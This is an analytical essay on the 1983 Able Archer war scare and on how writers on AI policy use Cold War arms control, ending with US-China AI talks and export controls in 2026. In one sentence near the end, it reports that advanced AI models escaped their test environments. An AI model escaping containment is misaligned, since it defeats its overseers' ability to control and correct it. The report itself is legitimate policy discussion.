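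Such reports usually reached Moscow without context or specific sources. Analysts there could easily mistake them for independent confirmation, although the officers had sent them only because Moscow had asked. Headquarters then demanded more reports. An intelligence service that rewards alarming reports and requires officers to file even when they have nothing to say will receive alarming reports whether or not the danger is growing.

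RYAN also included a computer model. The board's sources said that about 200 employees updated its 40,000 weighted data items on military, economic and political strength. The model calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the result had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month, but the board could not tell how far they influenced its thinking and found no link to military plans.

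### An airliner and a false alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The missiles in Europe affected how Soviet officials explained the shootdown afterward, though they had no direct part in it. According to press reports that the advisory board cites, those officials decided that Washington had engineered the incident to worsen relations and ensure the deployments went ahead. In late September Andropov, the Soviet leader, wrote in *Pravda* that recent events had dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

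On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected an error and did not treat the warning as real. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with averting a panicked retaliation. He may have, but he could not have ordered retaliation himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

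NATO's deployment did not cause this false alarm, since the Pershing IIs had not yet arrived and the warning was of missiles launched from the United States. A false warning of missiles from West Germany would have been more dangerous, because the officer on duty and his superiors would have had much less time to recognize the error.

### What Able Archer rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Staffs exchanged messages about imaginary forces, but the 1983 exercise came at the end of a long season of maneuvers that had included an airlift of 19,000 American troops to Europe.

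For the 1983 exercise, NATO substantially changed its message formats and its procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British report of March 1984 quoted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*. In earlier years, the imaginary forces had been at general alert from the start. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise took them from normal readiness through several stages of alert.

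American intelligence documented these Soviet reactions:

- **East Germany.** On the evening of 2 November fighter-bomber divisions began to staff their command posts around the clock. They had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment did so, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.
- **Poland.** The Fourth Air Army went on alert by order of the head of the Soviet Air Forces. An American intercept report said the alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".
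- **Flights and weapons.** Air units stopped flying from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- **Intelligence.** The Soviet Union flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers.

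The advisory board adds that about a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures, but the rest of that sentence is redacted. CIA officials later wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture, and American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilization. The alert was over by 11 November.

The dates of the exercise matter because they affect what the Soviet commanders could have been reacting to. The British report says it ran from 2 to 11 November, while the advisory board dates it to 7 to 11 November. Nate Jones, who wrote a book on Able Archer based on declassified documents, disputed the British dates in a letter reproduced in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), citing a US Air Force after-action report.

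If the board is right, the alert in East Germany began more than four days before the exercise, so Soviet commanders were responding to an exercise they expected. In that case, what NATO staffs did during the exercise cannot have started the alert, although the messages sent beforehand might have contributed.

### The evidence for real danger

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. On 5 November he saw a report of the alert in East Germany and discussed it with his commander, who asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots advised against it because the evidence was insufficient. He did not learn the details of the alert in Poland until he saw a message of 2 December.

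In a January 1989 memorandum, which the State Department printed in the same volume, Perroots wrote that the two reports were much more ominous together. He was not sure what he would have advised in November had he known everything then. Soviet leaders could have mistaken a real American alert, during an exercise that simulated one, for the start of the attack that the KGB had been told to look for. Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close war came, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

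After the government won a lawsuit over the release of the original memorandum, the State Department republished the official volume without the memorandum and other pages on Able Archer. The National Security Archive reposted the removed pages in November 2025.

The memorandum led the advisory board to investigate. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had believed an American first strike was becoming more likely, and that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO attack. It warned that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger." It also acknowledged that the depth of Soviet concern was difficult to gauge.

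The expense of Soviet precautions is some of the best evidence that the fear was real. In June 1984 CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a list of them. The Soviet Union had withheld army trucks from the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks, and kept soldiers in service longer. Casey argued that these steps were costly, which made Soviet expressions of concern harder to dismiss as bluster. In 1985 the Soviet missile forces also moved an alternate command post from Smolensk to Orenburg, out of the Pershing II's range.

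A colonel expressed the same worry in a confidential Soviet military journal in February 1984, complaining that during NATO's exercises of the previous year it had been difficult to tell training from actual preparation for large-scale aggression. The article dates from the time and is not a later recollection, but it opened with a similar remark by the defense minister, so the colonel may have been repeating the official line.

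### The evidence against

American intelligence agencies reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1984. In formal estimates that May and August, they said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The CIA had already leaned this way in a December 1983 analysis, included in a National Security Archive collection, which described Moscow as "playing up the 'war danger'".

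The analysts argued mainly that a country expecting nuclear attack would have done more than the Soviet Union, which put only a few air units on alert. Moscow also had obvious reasons to exaggerate its fears, since talk of war could strengthen European opposition to NATO's missiles and damage Reagan before the 1984 election. And many of the unusual military activities fit plans that had been developing for years.

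The advisory board replied that analysts did not know what a cautious Soviet alert would look like, because they had not seen a force-wide one since the Second World War. Moscow might have prepared quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared. This is a fair criticism of the estimates' confidence, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either a large or a small alert could be taken as evidence of fear.

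CIA officials who answered Perroots in 1989 agreed that the alert was worrisome but suggested another motive for some of the Soviet precautions. Andropov had needed the military's support to become leader and may have promised more money and stronger defenses in return. A frightening account of American intentions would have helped him. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, which reproduces their reply, the Pentagon's intelligence agency also attributed the measures mainly to instability in the Soviet leadership.

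The most direct challenge to the war scare account from a historian is Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly. After the Perroots memorandum appeared, Miles objected in *When the World's at Stake* (War on the Rocks, 2021) that people who describe a near miss focus on one passage in the memorandum and neglect the other new records.

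Miles's claim about RYAN is easier to reconcile with the board's account than it first appears, because a program can collect reports before it can turn them into a reliable warning. The KGB was certainly requesting information by 1983. But according to the board, it assembled a new section of 50 officers to process RYAN reports only in the winter of 1983 to 1984, and the low score from the computer model also dates from 1984.

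The alert is much better documented than any belief in Moscow that war was about to begin. Soviet planners had long assumed that NATO might attack under cover of a maneuver, and their own exercises rehearsed for this. Arming some aircraft during a large NATO exercise would have been a sensible precaution even for commanders who thought an attack very unlikely. But a partial alert could have been dangerous, because an accident or a stronger American response might have changed their minds.

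### What rests on one defector

Much of the popular account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and escaped from the Soviet Union in 1985. The table separates the claims that depend on him from those that other evidence also supports.

| Claim | Main evidence | Dependence on Gordievsky |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow ordered officers abroad to look for signs of attack | KGB documents and several other sources | Partial |
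| London sent alarming reports that its officers did not believe | His account of the London office | Heavy |
| By March 1983 KGB analysts thought Able Archer would be good cover for an attack | His debriefing, as Perroots summarized it | Complete, on the released evidence |
| The KGB used a computer model to judge the danger | Other information, available from 1987 | Little or none |
| Soviet air units went on alert in November 1983 | American intercepts and overhead photographs | None |

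Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert. Gordievsky himself said he had never believed in the threat, and thought RYAN might have been an internal political ploy. Gordievsky's testimony is good evidence of what Moscow asked its officers to do, but weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

The connection between RYAN and the Soviet alert is the least supported part of the story. On 8 or 9 November Moscow sent a telegram telling KGB offices in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases. Soviet air units had by then been on alert for almost a week, so the replies cannot have caused the Soviet alert. Earlier KGB warnings may have influenced the commanders, but the released records do not show that they did.

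### Did the scare change Reagan's outlook?

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. That week he and Secretary of State George Shultz also discussed a private channel to Moscow.

Reagan probably knew little or nothing about the alert, though the timing of his diary entry has encouraged the idea that Able Archer frightened him. The State Department's historians found only one document that might have told senior officials about the alert, an intelligence bulletin of 10 November, and they say it remains unclear what prompted the diary entry. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told the advisory board that he could not remember hearing about the exercise.

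Reports of more general Soviet anxiety are a more likely explanation. On 16 November, McFarlane wrote to Reagan that analysts and observers returning from the Soviet Union had all described a high level of anxiety. According to McFarlane, Reagan called the events "really scary" when he read Casey's list of Soviet precautions the following June.

McFarlane nonetheless denied that the scare had changed American policy. In a conversation that an official recorded in December 1988, he said that Reagan had always meant to build up strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. He described an important speech on Soviet relations in January 1984 as a step in that plan. He recalled Reagan thinking that the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that should not bother Washington or pretending to be afraid.

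The National Security Archive points out that Reagan's diary contradicts this. The diary shows that he took Soviet fear seriously enough to want to relieve it, and it is better evidence of his thinking than a recollection five years later. But it does not contradict McFarlane's claim that the turn to diplomacy was already planned, which agrees with Granieri's view that Reagan always saw the buildup as a way to reach deep arms cuts. Soviet fear probably gave Reagan another reason to pursue the diplomacy he already wanted.

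### Adding an accident to the payoff table

NATO's decision caused only part of the scare. The KGB began using its computer model in 1979, and Soviet leaders were also reacting to new American nuclear plans under Carter, Reagan's wider military buildup and the Strategic Defense Initiative. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany after Able Archer had ended, but Soviet officials were already worrying about the missile's short flight time in early 1983. CIA officials later listed NATO's progress toward deployment among the causes of Soviet fear.

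The payoff table in the first section left out the risk of accidental war. Suppose arming adds a 0.5 percent chance of accidental war, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000, or 5, and it applies both to arming alone and to the hedge. These figures are illustrative, like those in the original table, not estimates of the danger in 1983. As before, *p* is the probability that the rival is willing to accept limits.

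| Policy | Original expected payoff | With the risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate only | 30*p* − 20 | 30*p* − 20 |
| Arm only | −5*p* | −5*p* − 5 |
| Hedge | 8*p* − 2 | 8*p* − 7 |

The hedge now beats negotiating alone when 8*p* − 7 is greater than 30*p* − 20, which means *p* is below 13/22, or about 0.59. Without the accident, this upper threshold was about 0.82. The lower threshold stays at about 0.15 because the hedge and arming alone carry the same additional risk. A government that thinks its rival is probably willing, and puts *p* at 0.7, should hedge under the old figures but only negotiate under the new ones.

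At even odds the hedge is still the best choice, with an expected payoff of −3, against −5 for negotiating alone and −7.5 for arming alone. But if the chance of an accident is above about 1.5 percent, the hedge is never the best policy. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss from an accidental nuclear war were 10,000, a chance of 0.05 percent would have the same effect as 0.5 percent does here. Nobody can measure the risk in 1983 precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so no number for the table can be drawn from the historical dispute.

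The advisory board similarly recommended that intelligence estimates give both the probability of each explanation for Soviet behavior and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could reasonably have judged propaganda the most likely explanation, but mistaking real fear for propaganda would have been far more dangerous than the reverse.

Governments can also reduce the risk of misreading itself through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that do not limit capability. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from 7 November, a Soviet holiday. Soviet aircraft were not expected to fly that day anyway, so it was harder to notice that they had been grounded. By the spring of 1984, some American officials thought it wise to notify Moscow before future nuclear exercises.

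If such measures halve the chance of an accident under the hedge, and a government that only arms does not take them, the hedge's expected payoff becomes 8*p* − 4.5. The hedge is then better than negotiating alone up to a *p* of about 0.70, and better than arming alone at every value of *p*.

Arms talks do not provide this protection automatically. American and Soviet negotiators were still meeting in Geneva during Able Archer. McFarlane later wondered why the Soviets, if their fear was real, had not raised it through diplomatic channels in Washington.

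## How writers on AI strategy use Cold War arms control

Writers on AI policy draw conflicting advice from the Cold War. Some want the United States to compete with China and negotiate at the same time, while others want it to widen its lead first or to reject AI arms control altogether. Their advice depends partly on which episodes they choose, since the period produced both the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke from the start.

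### A review of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some study the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret and governments considered putting the technology under international control. Others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety rules.

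Hatz argues that much of this literature does not need AI and nuclear weapons to be alike, in response to the common objection that they are too different to compare. Writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, treat failed policies as warnings, and cite ambitious past proposals so that ambitious proposals now will be taken seriously.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues modeled "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" on mutual assured destruction. Rival states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans) because each could attack the others' critical AI infrastructure. The Cold War parallel makes the proposal easy to grasp. The 1983 war scare also suggests a danger, since a government that expects an attack may misread harmless activity.

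Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, as an example of a warning. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The United States made another such offer in April 1970, when it proposed a one-sided ban on multiple warheads. Citing an ambitious proposal as a precedent proves less, since governments seriously discussed international control after 1945 but never achieved it.

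Hatz reports that scholars use the INF Treaty as a precedent for AI treaties and as a source of lessons about verification. She does not mention the 1979 decision that preceded it. Someone who studies only the treaty can learn how inspectors checked compliance with a ban, but not how NATO threatened to deploy missiles, what it left unclear in its offer, or why the threat had not produced an agreement by 1983.

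### Competing while offering talks

In the AI Frontiers essay *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner call for a "dual-track strategy" toward China. They use the phrase in a general sense, to mean competing and cooperating at once, and do not mention NATO or 1979.

Brundage and Werner argue that China will build very powerful AI whatever Washington does. In their view, American controls on chip exports only delay this, and each tenfold increase in computing power improves the models less than the last. Both countries will therefore have dangerous systems, and both would suffer if a terrorist used one to design a pathogen or if humans lost control of one. They also worry that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or build a giant data center faster than the United States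 could. They want Washington to keep competing while assuring Beijing that it does not mean to destabilize the Chinese government.

Brundage and Werner's argument is closer to the Harmel Report than to the dual-track decision. Like NATO's ministers in 1967, they explain why strength and talks belong together, but they do not say which American capability Washington would limit in return for which Chinese concession. They may not need to, because the agreements they have in mind are guardrails against catastrophes that would hurt both countries, and each government might adopt those for its own protection. The two governments would have to bargain once a guardrail slowed one country more than the other.

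Their proposals for reassurance are modest. One is that the US government pay to fix security flaws in open-source software that everyone uses. A government seeking dominance could easily afford that too, so by Yoder's reasoning Beijing would learn little about US intentions from it.

Writers on AI strategy cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, as a precedent for verification. It is a good example of how rivals can develop verification methods together. But it took place after Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty, so it is little help in working out how to begin such work with a government that still refuses inspectors.

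Brundage and Werner also recommend confidence-building measures for military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* does too, suggesting dialogue, shared norms and possible agreements on keeping humans involved in early-warning systems. The 1983 scare only partly supports this idea, because the two governments were still talking to each other at the time, and a channel helps only if a frightened government is willing to use it.

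### Narrow talks under heavy pressure

McGuire also combines talks with competition in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but he expects little from the talks until the United States is much further ahead. He wrote the paper before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations and led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden.

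In his view, Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using dangerous models. He estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks it will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. So he would tighten export controls until the gap reached 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then have reason to welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its promises for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

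Until then, McGuire would limit the talks to safety and refuse to discuss export controls. He cites the two governments' first official dialogue on AI, in 2024. He says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the controls.

McGuire's main precedent is the Cuban missile crisis. He writes that American–Russian nuclear negotiations had produced "zero substantive results" before it, and that the hotline agreement and the test ban followed within months. He thinks Chinese leaders lack the fear that made the superpowers agree, because they never lived through a similar crisis.

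The crisis did help produce the test ban, but McGuire leaves out the years of talks before it. Eisenhower had offered a similar ban in 1959, so the negotiators had a formula ready when Khrushchev changed his mind. McGuire concedes that a dialogue with China could lay a foundation for later negotiations, and the test ban is a better example of that than his account suggests.

The Cold War record is mixed on whether a wider American lead would get China to agree to limits. Moscow gave way on limiting missiles in 1971, partly because it wanted to restrict American missile defense, and in the 1980s it badly wanted to get rid of the Pershing II. In both cases it hoped to stop a particular American weapon. When the Soviet Union was simply behind, it tended to refuse limits and keep building. It rejected an American freeze proposal in the 1960s, and in 1973 Brezhnev refused to stop testing multiple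 warheads when the United States already had them.

McGuire's plan also lacks NATO's 1979 promise that Soviet concessions could reduce the alliance's deployment. He would keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not get them eased by accepting limits. He does suggest that Beijing might gain some restraint on American AI, but a president with a two-year lead might see little reason to grant it, just as Nixon would not seriously offer to give up multiple warheads while the United States was far ahead.

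History also offers little support for his confidence that better AI would catch cheating. In the 1970s, the United States was richer and more technically advanced than the Soviet Union, but it failed to discover the scale of a Soviet biological weapons program with tens of thousands of workers.

### Would Beijing refuse to sign, or sign and cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject limits on AI entirely. They argue that American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that because China is behind, it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software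 and skilled people.

Dodge and Hochberg agree with McGuire that Beijing would act in bad faith, but their predictions are nearly opposite. McGuire says that China views arms control "with extreme skepticism" and would probably refuse real limits. Dodge and Hochberg say that China has "a strong preference" for AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Both could be right about different kinds of agreement, since China might welcome broad declarations and new international bodies but refuse limits that inspectors could check.

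An American offer of verifiable limits would test these predictions, because a government planning to cheat has less reason to admit inspectors. But a Chinese refusal would not prove that Beijing meant to cheat. Khrushchev refused to allow more than a few inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how weak the Soviet Union was.

Dodge and Hochberg's first historical example is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German forces after the First World War. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to respond. This failure of enforcement is a better reason to stay strong enough to respond to violations, which a hedge also requires, than to avoid signing treaties.

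Dodge and Hochberg's second example is the Soviet Union's "extremely poor track record" of compliance. The Soviet biological weapons program strongly supports their claim. But the Soviet Union did not return to atmospheric testing after 1963, and it largely kept to the main limits of SALT II. It also destroyed its missiles under inspection as the INF Treaty required, which Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss. NATO concluded that Russia later broke that treaty. Soviet leaders kept their promises more reliably when other governments could check. This record justifies distrust of unverified promises, but not of every agreement.

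Dodge and Hochberg answer that nobody can verify limits on AI. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day, so an inspector has nothing to count. If they are right, the better Soviet record under verifiable treaties gives little reassurance about a treaty on AI. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their article containing this argument, from ideas one of them had developed in conversation with it.

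The same part draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control between real adversaries is politically impossible. The INF Treaty looks like a counterexample, but a follower of Gray could reply that Gorbachev had changed the political relationship before he signed it. The Soviet records partly support that reply, since Gorbachev's predecessors refused similar terms.

It also cites "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programs. This is a fair warning against spreading AI capabilities in the name of safety, but it is less relevant to a treaty that only limits what each side may build.

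Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about Chinese intentions, the advantage they want to use will shrink. They cite estimates that American and allied control over key parts of the chip industry has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, this means that about 33 to 57 percent of the advantage would remain after eight years, the time between the dual-track decision and the INF Treaty. A government that expects its leverage to decline has a reason to seek a bargain early. Kissinger learned this in 1973, when he tried too late to limit multiple warheads.

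### Arms control in Chinese authors' words

McGuire reports that leading strategists in the Chinese military have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. His summary is secondhand and supports his case for pressure. But if it is accurate, citing the INF Treaty may do little to persuade Beijing of the value of arms control. The treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, but a Chinese strategist could note that the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States and collapsed four years after signing.

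Chinese scholars who meet regularly with American experts write more favorably about talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays published through a Tsinghua University center that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, writes that "AI safety cooperation serves the interests of both countries". She proposes expert dialogues, joint discussion of safety testing, and better communication about major AI incidents. She fears that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, much like the misreading that made 1983 dangerous.

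Sun Chenghao comes closest to discussing arms control directly. He thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems is difficult for now because of verification problems and "persistent deficits in strategic trust". He would build on the statement by Xi and Biden in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, first by bringing in other nuclear powers and then by extending the principle to other strategic systems. McGuire doubts that either government would give up AI in any other military field. The history of nuclear test bans suggests that such extensions are possible but slow. The United States signed a complete ban 33 years after the limited ban of 1963, and the Senate then rejected it.

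Sun also describes the 2024 dialogue differently from McGuire, saying that it covered AI risks and global governance and calling it a "cautious but meaningful step". Neither writer is neutral. Their accounts are compatible if the Chinese delegation raised export controls as a governance issue.

Qi Haotian, writing on military AI, warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He argues that they face more than a security dilemma, because each hopes to use the technology to improve its position, not merely to preserve the status quo. His argument is a problem for Brundage and Werner, as well as for more hopeful Chinese writers, because reassurance can calm a government that is only afraid but does much less to restrain one that also sees a chance to gain.

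Neither Xiao nor Sun bases the case for talks on a Cold War treaty. Their essays, published in English by a center at a state university, show what Chinese experts are willing to argue in public but are weaker evidence of what limits Chinese leaders would accept.

### Preparing limits before they are needed

Some writers want to start work on limits on AI before governments are ready to adopt them. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), organizers of a new initiative call on governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

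The history of multiple-warhead missiles is a strong argument for acting early, because a ban became much harder to verify once the missiles had been flight-tested. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed a halt in time, but Nixon did not want one. So anyone who prepares limits early must also persuade the leading country to accept them while it still benefits from its lead.

Several works in Hatz's review describe preparations governments could make. Baker, who studied nuclear verification, argues that verifying AI agreements might become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on hardware such as chips and develop the methods in advance. Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that restricted AI systems should be made easier to distinguish from permitted ones.

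The SS-25 missile resembled the banned SS-20, and the INF negotiators solved this problem by stationing monitors at a factory. Inspectors can therefore sometimes make up for a lack of visible differences, but these inspectors were looking for large objects that had to leave through the factory's gates.

Early limits on a technology also depend on guesses about how it will develop. Genetic engineering, for example, soon put the American judgment of biological weapons in doubt. An AI agreement based on today's models would need a way to change as the models change.

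### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval published in Russian, challenges the history other writers rely on. Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and many people credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors. The essay gives more weight to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after becoming democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built weapons anyway.

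The essay also warns against crediting arms control and deterrence alone for the absence of nuclear war, because luck played a large part in the Cuban missile crisis. The 1983 scare supports this. But much of the essay's evidence concerns efforts to stop many countries from getting a weapon, which is a different problem from hedging against one powerful rival. Historians can also trace some decisions about the INF Treaty through Soviet and American records.

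According to the essay, AI has not had a moment like the bombing of Hiroshima, which turned fear of a technology into political action. Recent reports that advanced models had escaped their test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents did not cause large-scale harm. McGuire similarly thinks that a crisis pushed the superpowers toward agreement, and both he and the essay oppose waiting for one. The INF Treaty suggests that governments need not wait for a catastrophe, since Gorbachev agreed to it partly because he feared what the Pershing II might do.

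Other critics focus on the technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, whereas governments can track nuclear material. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release powerful models. Releasing a model gives the public a new capability, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

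These objections weaken some Cold War lessons more than others. Methods for counting missiles are little help in counting AI models. But two lessons are about governments and would still apply if Washington and Beijing bargained over AI. Schelling argued that a threat must come with a believable promise, and governments find it hard to trade away a weapon that allies or generals have come to want.

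In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic support mattered a great deal in Cold War arms control. Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get the test ban through the Senate, and SALT II never came to a vote there. But in both cases, presidents negotiated abroad before they had settled the debate at home. The United States did act at home first on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union still expanded its own program. Rules for American AI companies may be worth having for Americans' own safety, but this case gives little reason to expect China to copy them.

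## How far US policy toward China in 2026 is a two-track policy

The Trump administration is already competing and negotiating with China at the same time. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese companies use to develop AI. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. Under NATO's 1979 offer, Soviet concessions could change how many missiles the alliance deployed. But the administration has not said that Chinese limits on AI would change what the United States builds or sells.

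### Staying ahead

Trump's stated aim is to keep the American lead. After Xi visited Washington in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more (McGuire estimated eight months) and said that a country in front does not open up its technology to the one behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, warns in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and argues that a continued American lead is the best defense.

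Military plans support the same conclusion. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' AI and drones.

Export controls belong on the arming track, even though they build nothing, because slowing China also widens the American lead. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under license. They cannot buy the newer Blackwell chips. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind".

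Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips they are not allowed to buy, through data centers in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The 16 November rule targets these rentals. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data center starts serving such customers.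 It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies.

If the estimate is right and the rule ended all these rentals, China would lose about a quarter of its AI computing. The actual loss should be smaller, because small rentals fall below the threshold and officials will consider license applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

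The rule came out three days before Trump met Xi, after a controversy over whether Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. The Commerce Department issued it, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The Treasury, under Bessent, therefore has a large part in both the controls and the talks. In 1979 NATO had separate groups for missiles and arms control but still connected their work. The Treasury would be well placed to connect chips and AI limits if Trump wanted it to.

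### Talks about incidents and human control

In September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The exchange took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The talks build on the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already held one in 2024.

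Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House a few days later. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The two governments' accounts differed in emphasis. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology. The Chinese government kept writing "AI" and added that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse and that AI must remain under human control. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

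On 10 November Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he also warned against illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods could make models safer in both countries, but it would not oblige either government to hold back a model that failed a test.

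### What came of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

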